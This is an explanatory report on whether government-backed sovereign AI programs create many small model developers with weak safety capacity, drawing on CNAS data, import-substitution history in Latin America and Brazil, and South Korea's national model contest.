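# Whether sovereign AI programs multiply under-resourced developers and dilute safety

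## Sovereign AI programs and the argument that they weaken safety

A sovereign AI program is a government-backed effort to build or control AI computing power, data or models at home. The United States and China hold about 90 percent of the computing power needed to develop and run the most advanced AI, and their companies have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Most other countries rent access from foreign firms or download models those firms give away. Many governments now spend public money to change this. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries.

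Critics usually object that sovereign AI programs waste money and fragment markets. The dilution argument is the separate claim that these programs lower safety overall by creating many small developers with weak safety capacity. Safety capacity is the staff, money, computing power and knowledge a developer needs to find out whether a model could help someone break into a network or build a weapon, and then to make it refuse. If many states each create a small developer, much of the world's AI could come from organizations with very little of this capacity.

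### Computing power, data and models

CNAS counts a project as sovereign AI when a government backs it, ties it explicitly to national strategic interests and puts substantial public money into one of three layers. The first is computing power, which covers data centers, supercomputers such as Germany's JUPITER, and schemes that give researchers and firms time on scarce chips. The second is data, which covers national training datasets and platforms for sharing them, such as India's AIKosha. The third is the models themselves, such as Switzerland's Apertus or Chile's Latam-GPT. Buying a data center does not by itself create a model developer, though it may make starting one cheaper.

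Model projects come in two kinds. In one, the developer trains a model from scratch. It starts with random values for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the software produces useful output, and does all of the training itself. A consortium led by the South Korean company SK Telecom did this for A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters. It trained the model on roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and the main phase took about 73 days on more than a thousand Nvidia chips.

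The developer of an adapted model takes someone else's model, called the base model, and trains it further, typically on text in a national language. The base is usually an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Adaptation is far cheaper than training from scratch. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put the cost of adaptation at single-digit millions of dollars per model. They expect a single training run for a large frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability of its day, to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A model trained from scratch can also become a base for others. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents.

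An adapted model starts with the abilities of its base model and any safeguards the original developer added, such as training and filters that make a model refuse or avoid harmful outputs. A developer that builds a model from scratch has to add its own safeguards.

### How much control states are after

Some of the rhetoric around sovereign AI suggests complete independence. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) reports that South Korea's lead strategist has called for "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of an AI system depends on a foreign company or government. The "stack" is everything an AI system depends on, from minerals and electricity through chips and data centers to models and applications.

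Hardly any analyst thinks a country can own the whole AI stack. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a Brookings Institution report by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), calls full-stack sovereignty "structurally infeasible for almost any country" because a few firms or states dominate many of its layers. The United States designs the leading chips but relies on Taiwan to make them and on the Netherlands for the machines that print them. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, reaches the same conclusion about self-sufficiency for most countries. Joshi (2026) agrees in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, which draws on the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates. Both wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, complains that policymakers argue over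 fully closed and fully open systems and have no terms for the "partial sovereignty" that countries actually practice.

A state can have partial sovereignty over AI without training its own model. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish control over training from control over inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. A state that runs a downloaded model on its own machines keeps its service going whatever a foreign supplier decides, and they estimate the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They estimate that independently testing models and training people to operate them would together cost tens of millions a year. Belli also includes AI-safety frameworks among the eight layers a sovereign state needs, along with data, energy and computing power. Under these broader definitions, a program may pay for testers without ever producing a model.

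### Why governments want it

Fear of being cut off has become the most urgent motive for sovereign AI programs, especially since June 2026, when an American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. In February, CNAS (2026) had already described many countries as hedging against the chance that the United States would change the rules or restrict access. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it afterwards. That possibility was enough for Europe to build Galileo, at great expense and despite their alliance.

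Governments also have narrower security concerns. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad, and Chatham House reports growing concern about it even among US allies. Governments are wary of running military analysis or power grids on systems that another state could monitor or disable.

Other projects start from concerns about language and culture. Models that learn mostly from English text do worse in Thai or Punjabi, and they can reflect foreign assumptions. Singapore put about $52 million into SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, partly to avoid what its makers saw as a "West Coast American bias". Taiwan built its TAIDE model partly to counter Chinese models that have to conform to "core socialist" values. Tanner and colleagues add industrial policy as a motive, since governments want the jobs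 and profits and dread becoming mere consumers of foreign AI. They also cite the hope that having an AI industry will give a country more say in negotiations over international rules.

These motives call for different programs. A government that mainly wants a model that works well in Thai can adapt a foreign one instead of training its own. A government that fears being cut off may not trust a foreign base model at all. CNAS says this fear is why more countries are training models from scratch.

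### Import substitution

Import substitution is a policy of using tariffs, quotas or other protection to replace imports with domestic production. A government that wants a car industry, for example, taxes foreign cars heavily or limits how many can be imported. The domestic price rises, and companies that could not have survived against imports can make a profit. Many governments in Latin America, Asia and Africa followed some version of the policy in the decades after the Second World War, hoping that young industries would learn while protected and eventually manage without protection. Critics answered that protection often filled a small national market with producers too small to be efficient. The dilution argument is a similar complaint, applied to safety instead of cost.

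Sovereign AI programs vary in how protectionist they are. Tanner and colleagues say a government is pursuing industrial strategy if it builds domestic capacity while leaving the market open to challengers, and protectionism if it discriminates against foreign providers and promotes national champions. By that test, a public supercomputer open to everyone is clearly industrial strategy. President Emmanuel Macron's call in November 2025 for a European preference in public procurement, which CSET quotes, is closer to protectionism.

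### The dilution argument, step by step

Critics have made parts of the argument separately. For instance, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker* (2025) describes states duplicating capacity in "a scattering of isolated efforts, each weaker on its own". This criticism is about lost strength, and reaching a conclusion about safety from it takes six steps, each of which depends on conditions that may not hold.

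1. Protection brings entry. Public money, reserved contracts or barriers to foreign suppliers lead organizations to develop models that they would otherwise have left alone. The programs therefore have to add developers, and a subsidy to a company that was training models anyway adds none. The protection also has to bite. A tariff makes an imported car expensive, but a ministry can download many foreign models for nothing, so a domestic developer needs either a subsidy or customers who prefer, or are obliged, to buy at home.

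2. The entrants are small, and they stay small. What matters is size relative to the cost of serious safety work. The step fails if a rich state funds one large developer, if several states pool their money, or if weak entrants soon merge or close.

3. Small developers do less safety work. The economic reason would be fixed costs: designing a good test for dangerous capabilities costs much the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Those costs have to be large, and size has to count for more than law, competition or the convictions of the people in charge. The missing work also has to go undone. A developer with hardly any safety staff might still release a reasonably safe model if the safeguards of its base model survive adaptation, or if a state body does the testing.

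4. Dangerous capability spreads. More developers means more models that someone can steal, leak, publish or misuse. For this to make the world less safe, the new models have to put something harmful within reach of people who could not reach it before. A national model weaker than those already free to download adds little, unless the chips and skills behind it later go into something stronger.

5. Testing falls behind. Evaluation coverage is the share of relevant models that a competent party outside the developer has tested, and how thoroughly. It drops if models that need testing multiply faster than testers do. That in turn supposes that the programs bring few testers of their own, and that the existing AI safety institutes (state bodies that test AI models and study their risks) cannot make up the difference by dividing the work.

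6. Common rules weaken. A government with its own developer has something to lose from a strict international rule, and more such governments make agreement harder. This needs the same governments to have been readier to accept strict rules without a developer. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop in June 2026, reports that sovereignty debates in middle powers and emerging economies rarely dwell on shared catastrophic risks. That fits the step, but it is weak support, since a state with no program at all might be just as uninterested.

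Most of this argument fails if the programs add no developers. But the three harms at the end do not depend equally on the earlier steps, so part of the conclusion could hold even if the claim about small developers and safety work were false. Testing could fall behind even if every new developer were careful, because there would be more models to test. Rules could weaken even if the new developers were large and well funded, and perhaps more so, because a national champion has more influence at home than a small laboratory.

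### Frazier's warning about strong sovereignty

A better-known criticism of sovereign AI is nearly the opposite. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025), published in April 2025 by the legal publication Lawfare, defines AI sovereignty as domestic control over data, computing power, talent and energy. "Strong" sovereignty means that all of these come from domestic sources, while "weak" sovereignty allows trusted allies to control some of them. Frazier thought that most states had so far accepted the weak kind, and that the United States was pushing them towards the strong kind. His main evidence was an American rule of January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The United States rescinded the rule that May, but he had also cited a wider "America First" turn in its AI policy.

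Frazier fears that AI development will become centralized in two ways. National security concerns give governments a reason to channel it through approved institutions with security clearances, and the cost of chips and data centers then favors large state-backed bodies with ties to the military. In his account, funding shifts to military uses, research that once crossed borders moves into secure laboratories, and open-source projects and public-interest work in health or education lose people and money. As states arm themselves against one another, they cooperate less, and the arms race that everyone feared begins.

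Frazier does write of a "proliferation" of state-backed initiatives, so the two arguments start from the same observation. The world could have many developers even if each country had only one or two. The arguments differ on what those developers are like. The dilution argument concerns small organizations that lack the resources for safety work. Frazier's champions are large and close to the state, and any danger from them comes from what governments want them to do and how little outsiders can see. The arguments also differ on openness. Frazier counts open models among the things that strong sovereignty would destroy, whereas in the dilution argument a poorly guarded open model from a national program is one of the ways harm spreads. If governments did keep their models in secure laboratories, as he expects, dangerous capability should spread more slowly, at least through downloads.

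He proposes two remedies that reflect his diagnosis. The first is national endowments for public-interest AI, which governments would fund with a fixed share of their military AI budgets (he suggests five percent). The second is agreements under which states would share technology by default and would have to justify withholding it. Neither is aimed at the safety capacity of small developers.

### Chatham House's case for sovereign strategies

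Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, considers sovereign AI from the position of middle powers, states that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still want to influence how people build, use and govern it. It defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. It accepts that no country can be fully self-sufficient, not even the United States or China, but argues that a middle power can gain real control by choosing where to specialize, where to depend on others and where to cooperate. It sets out four ways of doing so.

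A state can specialize, as the Netherlands has through ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines. It can align with one of the two leaders and bargain hard over the terms, as the United Arab Emirates did with Washington. It can pool money and computing power with neighbors, the way European countries once formed Airbus to compete with the dominant aircraft makers. Or it can hedge, as Japan does by buying American chips and cloud services while paying for Japanese-language models for government use.

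These strategies would have very different effects on the number of developers. Specializing in chip equipment creates no new model developer, and aligning with another country and using its models generally doesn't either. Sharing should produce fewer and larger developers than separate national efforts. Hedging comes closest to what the dilution argument describes, since it encourages each state to adapt several open-weight models to its own language and laws.

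Chatham House argues from leverage and national interest, and addresses safety mostly indirectly. For example, it says that states that align should keep enough technical capacity at home to monitor and evaluate the foreign systems they use, so that they can leave if the terms get worse. Experts who can do that can also look for dangers. Hedging takes even more expertise, because the state has to combine and maintain systems from several suppliers. Chatham House recommends it only to countries that already have deep technical skill and have the resources for coordination, and it names Singapore and Japan.

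## Why protected markets filled with small producers under import substitution

The dilution argument starts from two claims that economists first made about factories, that protection draws in new producers and that those producers are small. The economists Eastman and Stykolt argued in 1960, with Canada in mind, that protection often left firms smaller because it attracted more of them. They were answering many supporters of import substitution in the 1950s who, according to Krugman (1986) in *Industrial Organization and International Trade*, had argued that a protected firm would sell more at home and that its costs would fall as it grew.

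### How a protected price draws in firms

A firm that wants to make cars has to pay for a plant, tools and designs however few it sells. Call this fixed cost F, expressed as an amount per year. Each car then costs a further c in materials and labor. The country buys Q cars a year, protection holds the price at P, and n identical firms share the market equally, so each sells Q/n cars. A firm's yearly profit is

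(P − c) × Q/n − F

As long as this is above zero, another firm has a reason to enter. Each entrant takes sales from the rest, and entry stops when profit reaches zero, at

n = (P − c) × Q / F

Suppose F is $2 million, c is $2,000 and the country buys 20,000 cars a year. At a price of $2,500, each car contributes $500 towards fixed costs, or $10 million across the whole market. That is enough to cover the fixed costs of 5 firms producing 4,000 cars each. If protection raises the price to $4,000, each car contributes $2,000, and the $40 million total supports 20 firms producing 1,000 cars each. The average cost of a car (c plus that car's share of F) rises from $2,500 to $4,000. A single firm supplying the whole market could make the same cars for $2,100 each.

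Buyers pay $30 million a year more at the higher price, but the firms make no more profit because all the extra money goes on 15 more sets of plant, tools and designs. Firms that only just cover their costs also have no money to spare for work that neither the law nor their customers demand, which could include safety work.

The formula rests on strong assumptions. One is that the price stays at P however many firms enter. Eastman and Stykolt had in mind an industry with few enough firms to collude, where only the threat of imports kept prices down. A tariff raises the price firms can charge before imports undercut them, and a strict quota or a ban can remove that limit. The formula also ignores that people buy fewer cars at $4,000 than at $2,500, which would leave room for fewer than 20 firms. And it assumes that anyone may enter, that nobody exports, and that a small plant has the same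 fixed cost as a big one.

Protected markets can fill with small producers even without collusion. Krugman describes a model by Dixit and Norman (1980) in which firms compete, each choosing its output while taking the others' as given. A bigger market then supports more firms, but less than proportionally more, and average cost falls. Dividing a market has the opposite effect. Suppose demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and a common market of four equal countries supports 9 firms. If the countries close their markets to one another, each supports 4 firms, for a total of 16, each half the previous size. The total can therefore grow a lot without any one country having many producers.

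Subsidies can have a similar effect. Horstmann and Markusen (1985), in *Up Your Average Cost Curve*, studied export subsidies when firms can enter freely. In Krugman's summary, smaller scale or worse terms of trade offset the whole subsidy, leaving the country that pays it worse off.

In Venables's (1985) model, however, a small tariff can lower the price at home, because it draws firms into the protected country and the extra competition more than offsets the tariff. Krugman regards all of these models as special cases and thinks small changes in their assumptions could reverse their conclusions. Evidence from real industries therefore matters a good deal.

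### Cars in Latin America

Krugman's classic case of excess entry is the Latin American car industry. Baranson (1969), in *Automotive Industries in Developing Countries*, a study for the World Bank, counted 90 firms making or assembling vehicles in eight countries in 1965. Sixteen of them were in Uruguay, for which he had no output figures. The other seven countries looked like this:

| Country | Firms | Vehicles in 1965 | Vehicles per firm | Share of content made locally |
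|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 12 | 196,800 | 16,400 | 72–90% |
| Brazil | 11 | 180,800 | 16,400 | 95–100% |
| Mexico | 12 | 126,700 | 10,600 | 60% |
| Venezuela | 16 | 53,500 | 3,300 | 5–14% |
| Peru | 7 | 3,000 | 430 | 30% |
| Colombia | 5 | 2,800 | 560 | 25–40% |
| Costa Rica | 11 | 1,300 | 120 | assembly only |

(Some of the figures for the smaller countries may be planned capacity, so the true output could be lower still.)

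Baranson estimated that costs per vehicle stopped falling at about 120,000 vehicles a year for assembly, 240,000 for engines and 600,000 for stamping body panels. The average firm in each of these countries produced far fewer. The main producers in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico had costs 60 to 150 percent above American ones. A small plant needed less equipment than a big one, so fixed cost was not constant, but it fell much less than output did. One European firm estimated that a plant making 180,000 small cars a year required an investment of $125 million, or about $700 per car of yearly output, while a plant making 3,000 required $25 million, or about $8,300 per car.

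The smallest producers mostly assembled imported kits. Kit assembly takes little equipment, so the fixed cost F is low and even a very small market has room for several firms. Low volume also raises an assembler's unit costs less than those of a firm that makes its own engines and panels. Baranson reported an Indian manufacturer's estimates for the same car at different volumes. With 28 percent of the content made in India, the car cost 52 percent more than in Europe at 3,000 a year and 43 percent more at 12,000. With 97 percent made in India, it cost three times the European figure at 3,000 a year and about twice at 12,000.

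In Argentina the six largest manufacturers each built between 13,000 and 57,000 vehicles in 1965, and seven others each built between about 500 and 6,600. Together they made 68 models. (Baranson's list of 13 firms includes one that merged into another late that year.) Each manufacturer insisted on developing its own suppliers, so the country might have half a dozen makers of radiators or batteries. Locally bought materials and parts were the largest part of the cost of a vehicle, and they cost 3.3 times as much as in the United States. Much of the inefficiency was therefore among the suppliers.

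Governments often encouraged many firms to enter protected markets. Baer's *Import Substitution and Industrialization in Latin America* quotes the economist Tibor Scitovsky's explanation that governments, having shut out foreign competitors, admitted many domestic firms so that these firms would at least compete with each other. On this account, the number of firms was partly a policy choice, and high profits explain only why firms were willing to enter.

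Around 1963, Time magazine reported that Argentina had attracted 26 car companies in four years and that only 12 remained. The four biggest could build 180,000 cars a year, but Argentines had bought 100,000 the year before. Eleven producers were planning plants in Venezuela, where people bought 28,000 cars a year. Argentine car prices fell 28 percent relative to wholesale prices between 1960 and 1964, whereas the formula requires a constant price. Baranson thinks competition among the new manufacturers largely explains the fall.

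The number of firms can't explain all of the high costs, either. Argentina and Brazil had nearly the same number of firms and similar output, but a light truck from the same international manufacturer cost 2.5 times as much in Argentina as in the United States, and 1.7 times as much in Brazil. Baranson attributes the gap to Brazil's larger market, longer experience, paid-off equipment and better suppliers. Price controls helped too. He warns that he could not separate the cost of small scale from the cost of inexperience. His figures are consistent with the excess-entry explanation, but they don't show how much of the extra cost came from entry.

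### Arica

Chile, which Baranson's count leaves out, put its car industry in Arica, a port on the edge of the Atacama Desert, 1,200 miles from the main market in Santiago. Silva (1988), in *La política de localización industrial en Arica (Chile)*, explains the choice mainly by geopolitics. Arica was close to Peru and Bolivia, and the government wanted to develop it despite its small local market and lack of skilled workers. Firms could import car parts and machinery into Arica cheaply, while prohibitive duties kept out most finished cars.

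In *Southerly Trade Winds*, the American journalist Diuguid (1966) reported that by 1962, 20 firms in Chile were making some 40 car models, and only two made more than 1,000 cars a year. Some were hardly more than a garage with hand tools and a manual. Part of each car's value had to be Chilean, but firms could meet this rule by counting labor and transport costs or through creative bookkeeping. Some even flew cars to Santiago, since the customer would pay for it anyway. A small Citroën that sold for $800 in France cost over $3,000 in Chile. The company said taxes made up 40 percent of the Chilean price, which still leaves about $1,800 before tax.

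Like Arica, the worked example ended with 20 small firms, but Arica fits the formula less well than that match suggests. Firms with access to foreign currency made considerable profits, which free entry should have competed away. Chileans would also have bought an estimated 40,000 vehicles a year even at those prices, far more than the plants were making, so weak demand did not keep the plants small. Diuguid's account suggests that shortages of foreign currency and parts were much of the reason. When he visited the Citroën plant in 1966, about 400 cars were standing unfinished because they were missing parts.

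The number of assemblers in Chile eventually fell when the country began to require that half of a car's value come either from Chile or from parts bartered with other members of a Latin American free-trade association. Only Argentina took part in the exchange, so every assembler without a major sister plant there had to close. Five makes survived, which people in the trade still thought was too many.

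### Brazil's reserved computer market

Brazil's computer policy is the closest technological parallel to sovereign AI. In 1977 the military government began protecting domestic makers of data-processing equipment to gain technological autonomy, and it shut foreign companies out of the microcomputer market entirely. Brazilian firms reverse-engineered IBM and Apple machines and sold the copies at home.

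Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, collected eight years of newspaper price lists covering 513 Brazilian computer models. Because the machines differed in memory, disk size and many other features, they estimated how much each feature added to the price, then compared what the same set of features cost in Brazil and the United States. A similar computer cost 70 to 100 percent more in Brazil. The Brazilian industry improved quickly, but its combination of price and performance stayed three to five years behind. The published version, Luzio and Greenstein (1995), again reports a usual lag of three years or more, and finds that Brazil advanced more slowly than its potential foreign competitors.

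This case gives much less support to the idea of excess entry. Ten firms had about 80 percent of legal sales. Luzio and Greenstein's list of suggested reasons for failure includes policies that *limited* the entry of new suppliers and a rule that forced computer makers to buy Brazilian components at two to five times international prices. So protection can make an industry expensive and backward without crowding it. The firms were still small by world standards, since the whole legal industry made only about 99,000 microcomputers in 1990.

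Individual buyers mostly evaded the policy by buying smuggled machines, which by one estimate made up 65 percent of the Brazilian market by 1991. Large companies and public bodies could not do this because inspectors could easily raid them, so they became almost the only customers of the domestic firms.

The protection ended quickly after Fernando Collor, who had promised to dismantle it, became president in 1990. The dollar price of a computer of a given quality had been falling by about 5 percent a quarter, and it began falling by about 15 percent a quarter. Manufacturers dropped inefficient product lines, and several declined steeply. Many engineers lost their jobs, and others became sales representatives for joint ventures with multinationals.

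### What import substitution achieved

In *The Political Economy of Import-Substituting Industrialization in Latin America* (1968), the economist Albert Hirschman suspected that critics had exaggerated the failure of import substitution, and he called the insistence on having failed yet again *fracasomania*. Opinion had changed quickly. In 1949 Raúl Prebisch, one of the region's most prominent economists, called industrialization the most important means of expansion. By 1963 he was complaining of tariffs above 500 percent and a proliferation of industries that had deprived Latin America of the benefits of specialization and scale. Hirschman thought it more likely that the policy had good and bad sides from the start and that the bad ones took a few years to show.

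Judging import substitution by Arica alone would miss most of what happened, including a good deal that was positive. By Baer's figures, Latin American manufacturing grew by about 6 percent a year between 1950 and 1967, while the economy as a whole grew by 4.8 percent. He also points out that every country that industrialized after Britain went through a stage of replacing imports, usually with government help. The policy may not have caused the growth, though, and industrial employment grew less than half as fast as output.

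Hirschman's reservation was that firms in the new industries learned less than earlier industrializers had in Europe, North America or Japan. They imported their machines and methods, and often began by adding the last touches to a nearly finished product. This made industrialization smoother, but left firms fewer technical problems to solve themselves. That could keep small entrants small, because a firm that has only finished other people's products may find the next stage hard.

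### South Korea and the conditions for success

Some protected producers did well, and scale seems to have been one reason. Before India devalued its currency in 1966, the passenger car that Baranson studied, built at about 5,700 a year, cost 2.2 times as much as its European equivalent. A heavy truck from another manufacturer in the same protected economy cost only 23 percent more than the European one. That manufacturer built about 19,000 a year, not far below the European producer's 30,000. After the devaluation, the truck's export price was 6 percent below the European price.

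South Korea also protected its car industry, which produced Hyundai. *Developmental States and Industrial Policy in the Automotive Industry* (Lozano Martinez, 2019) compares it with Mexico. In the 1960s the two governments had very similar plans, which included using more local parts and limiting the number of firms so that each could reach a decent size. But foreign carmakers were already assembling cars in Mexico, and they blocked the first version of the Mexican plan by forcing the government to let them take part. Korea had no major foreign producers and only a weak domestic industry, so its government could choose which firms to admit.

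Limiting entry is not enough, though. Suppose the government in the worked example had licensed only two firms and kept the price at $4,000. Each would make 10,000 cars at an average cost of $2,200 and earn a profit of $1,800 per car. The waste would be gone, but buyers would pay as much as before and the firms would have little reason to improve.

In the usual account of Korean industrial policy, the state dealt with this by tying its support to exports. Foreign customers had no reason to pay the protected Korean price, so a company that had to sell abroad needed to bring its costs and quality close to world standards. Exporting also let it build larger plants than the home market could support. A comparison of two countries can't show how much of Hyundai's success came from export pressure and how much from having few rivals at home. But the two work well together, and Arica in 1962 had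 many producers and no pressure to export.

### How AI models differ from cars

The formula needs some changes before it is useful for AI. One more copy of a trained model costs almost nothing. Running the model takes chips and electricity, but a ministry has to pay for those whichever model it uses. With c close to zero, the number of developers a market can support is roughly R/F, where R is the yearly revenue from selling models and F is the yearly cost of developing one. A car plant eventually gets big enough that growing further saves nothing, but a model developer can always spread its training costs over more users. On cost alone, there is no reason to have even a second developer of an equivalent model. Any case for more than one has to rest on differences between models, such as how well they handle Thai, or on the security of having another supplier.

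Foreign AI models are also much harder to keep out than imported cars were, and few governments try. Because foreign open-weight models are free to download, a domestic developer can charge only what its customers will pay for local-language support, confidentiality or protection against being cut off by foreign suppliers. In many countries, that may not be enough to support even one developer.

Subsidies and public purchasing have to do the work of the tariff. Public bodies that must buy domestic models are in the same position as the Brazilian offices that could not risk a smuggled computer, and their budgets add to R. A grant works on the other side of the formula, by reducing the cost that a developer has to recover from customers. If the state pays an amount s towards each developer's fixed cost, the number of developers becomes

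n = R / (F − s)

If public bodies spend $20 million a year on domestic models and each developer needs $10 million a year, the market supports two developers. If each developer gets a grant of $6 million a year, it needs only $4 million from sales, so the market supports five. If grants cover the whole cost, the number of developers depends only on how many the government chooses to fund.

A subsidy gives a government more control over entry than a tariff does. The government can pay for one developer, or fund several and drop the weaker ones in stages, as South Korea does in its contest for AI models. A subsidy also costs the treasury money every year, while a tariff often raises some, so the finance ministry has a recurring reason to ask whether the country needs a fifth developer. But governments can find it hard to stop paying. Krugman describes a firm that makes an irreversible investment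 because it knows the government will then find it worthwhile to support the firm. The government would be better off if it could rule out the subsidy in advance. A company that has already built the national model is well placed to try this.

How many developers enter will depend heavily on what kind of model the programs fund. Adapting a model costs a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run does, and it is more like assembling a kit, because the entrant buys or downloads the most expensive part. If sovereign AI programs do produce something like Arica, it will probably be among developers that adapt models. Few countries could pay for even one frontier developer. But if each country funded one modest developer that trained models from scratch, the worldwide total could still be large, much as in the example of the divided market. Unlike a car, though, a good open-weight model from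 one country can serve its neighbors at almost no extra cost, so they may not need to build their own.

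## How many model developers sovereign programs have created

The dilution argument depends on sovereign AI programs adding developers. The closest thing to a count of these developers is the CNAS index, which tracks projects. It grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 by the middle of 2026. That increase overstates the number of new developers, because most of the projects don't train models and some of the rest pay companies that were already training them.

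### What CNAS counts

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts a project only if a government has committed to it in a document, such as a law, contract or grant agreement, and has contributed resources, which can be cash, land or time on a public supercomputer. If the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. Adapting a foreign model qualifies, but buying ready-made access to one generally does not. CNAS excludes the United States and China.

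Sovereign AI has spread quickly beyond rich countries. In 2023, CNAS found 16 governments backing projects, mostly in Europe, East Asia and the Gulf. By mid-2026 it found 67 countries plus the European Union, with newcomers including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay. Governments launched 41 projects in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024 but fewer than the 51 launched in the second half of 2025. Forty percent of the countries back only one project.

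Most of the recent growth is in data centers and schemes for sharing computing power. Infrastructure made up 80 percent of new projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62 percent in the previous half-year, and data projects made up another 5 percent. That leaves about six new model projects, or a few more if some projects fall into two categories. Models account for 32 percent of all projects in the index.

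### From projects to developers

The model projects don't match developers one to one either. Catalonia's Aina and Spain's ALIA are separate projects, though the Barcelona Supercomputing Center works on both. OpenEuroLLM, which trains models for European languages, is one entry, although organizations in several countries take part. SK Telecom's A.X K1 is also one entry, with seven partners, including a game company and two universities, but the consortium produces one model. CNAS also includes projects that governments have formally announced but not started, and some of these may never train a model.

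By June 2026, CNAS had tracked about 63 model projects. Of these, 21 trained models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024, and 25 named the base model they had adapted. That leaves 17 or slightly more that disclosed neither, since a few projects do both. (CNAS also puts the share trained from scratch at about 40 percent, but 21 out of 63 is a third. The higher figure may leave out projects that don't disclose how they build their models.)

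Some of the 63 are duplicates or exist mainly on paper, while a few contain more than one organization that trains models. Allowing for both, perhaps 45 to 60 organizations train or adapt models with sovereign AI money, and about 20 of them train from scratch. This is a rough estimate, and even its lower end could be too high if many announced projects stall.

Sixty developers would be about one for each country in the index, whereas Baranson counted 90 vehicle firms in eight Latin American countries. If developers are multiplying, it is mainly because many governments each want one, as in the earlier example of a common market that split into four, since few national markets are crowded the way Argentina's car market was.

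CNAS does not record what each developer would have done without public money. For small languages, the programs probably did create something new. Private investors seem unlikely to pay for many models in Greek or Bulgarian, and Greece and Bulgaria now each have one. In countries that already had a software industry, the money is more likely to go to existing companies.

Counting companies that advertise "sovereign" AI would give a much higher but misleading number, because a company can offer such a product by installing a foreign model in a local data center, without developing a model itself. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) surveyed this market in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* and found that most of the smaller companies' products are built on foreign technology.

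### How big the models are and how far they lag

All the national models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier, according to CNAS. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, making them at least 40 times smaller than Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Parameter count is a crude guide to ability, though, since a well-trained small model can beat a larger, older one.

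Money is just as unevenly spread. By CNAS's figures, about nine-tenths of the disclosed money comes from ten countries, and almost two-thirds from just two, the United Arab Emirates and Japan. Elsewhere, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, which has to pay for data centers as well as models. That is well short of the billion dollars or more that Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single frontier training run to cost by 2027.

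Even a rich program may choose not to build a model from scratch. Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the CNAS index, gives the example of K2-Think in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, on his newsletter consensusdrift. The Emirates released K2-Think, a reasoning model, in September 2025. Its developers built it on Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

A model that lags well behind the best ones can still be worth having. CNAS reports that Ticino's version of Apertus translates the canton's confidential documents better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. For a government that needs to translate sensitive documents, that may matter more than how the model ranks globally.

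South Korea's models are the main exception on size. SK Telecom's second model in the national contest, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in A.X K1 (An and Seo, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*). LG AI Research told An and Seo that it had to scale up its model considerably because small models alone would not close the gap with the big foreign companies. In August 2026, a model from the startup Motif Technologies ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of benchmarks, and no model from outside the United States and China ranked higher.

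### South Korea's contest

In 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, to develop sovereign AI models. It offered them chips and data, and planned to drop teams in stages until two remained. The target was about 95 percent of the performance of leading global models, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

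Some of these teams were not new developers. LG AI Research presented version 4.0 of its EXAONE model in July 2025, and SK Telecom obtained its own chips for A.X K1. Both would probably have trained models without the contest. The contest may have had more influence on how they trained them, because the ministry insisted that each team train its own model.

According to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry explained that it encouraged teams to use open-source work, but the rule required them to start from newly initialized weights (the model's parameters) and train them themselves.

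Naver Cloud broke this rule with its encoders, the components that turn video and sound into a form the rest of a model can process. Naver wrote in its technical report that it had taken the encoders' weights from an existing open model and used them unchanged. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that using an outside encoder was common practice, but he objected that Naver had kept the weights frozen while training the rest of the model. Naver said that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed part was small, but only after the evaluation was over. The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026.

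Ryu was worried about teams "free-riding on someone else's training experience", so the purpose of the rule was to make Korean companies learn to train models themselves. He also said that later rounds would score teams on how much of the training they did. The rule has little to do with the danger of being cut off, since Naver already had a copy of the frozen weights and a foreign supplier could not have switched them off. The rule encourages developers to repeat work that they could have downloaded, and it pushes companies that might have adapted a foreign model towards training from scratch.

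The ministry then refilled one of the empty places, which gave another developer a reason to enter a contest meant to reduce their number. It invited applications from ten consortia that had missed out earlier and from any company able to form a new one, and Motif won the place. Ryu said that if nobody suitable had applied, the ministry might have concentrated the chips on the three remaining teams.

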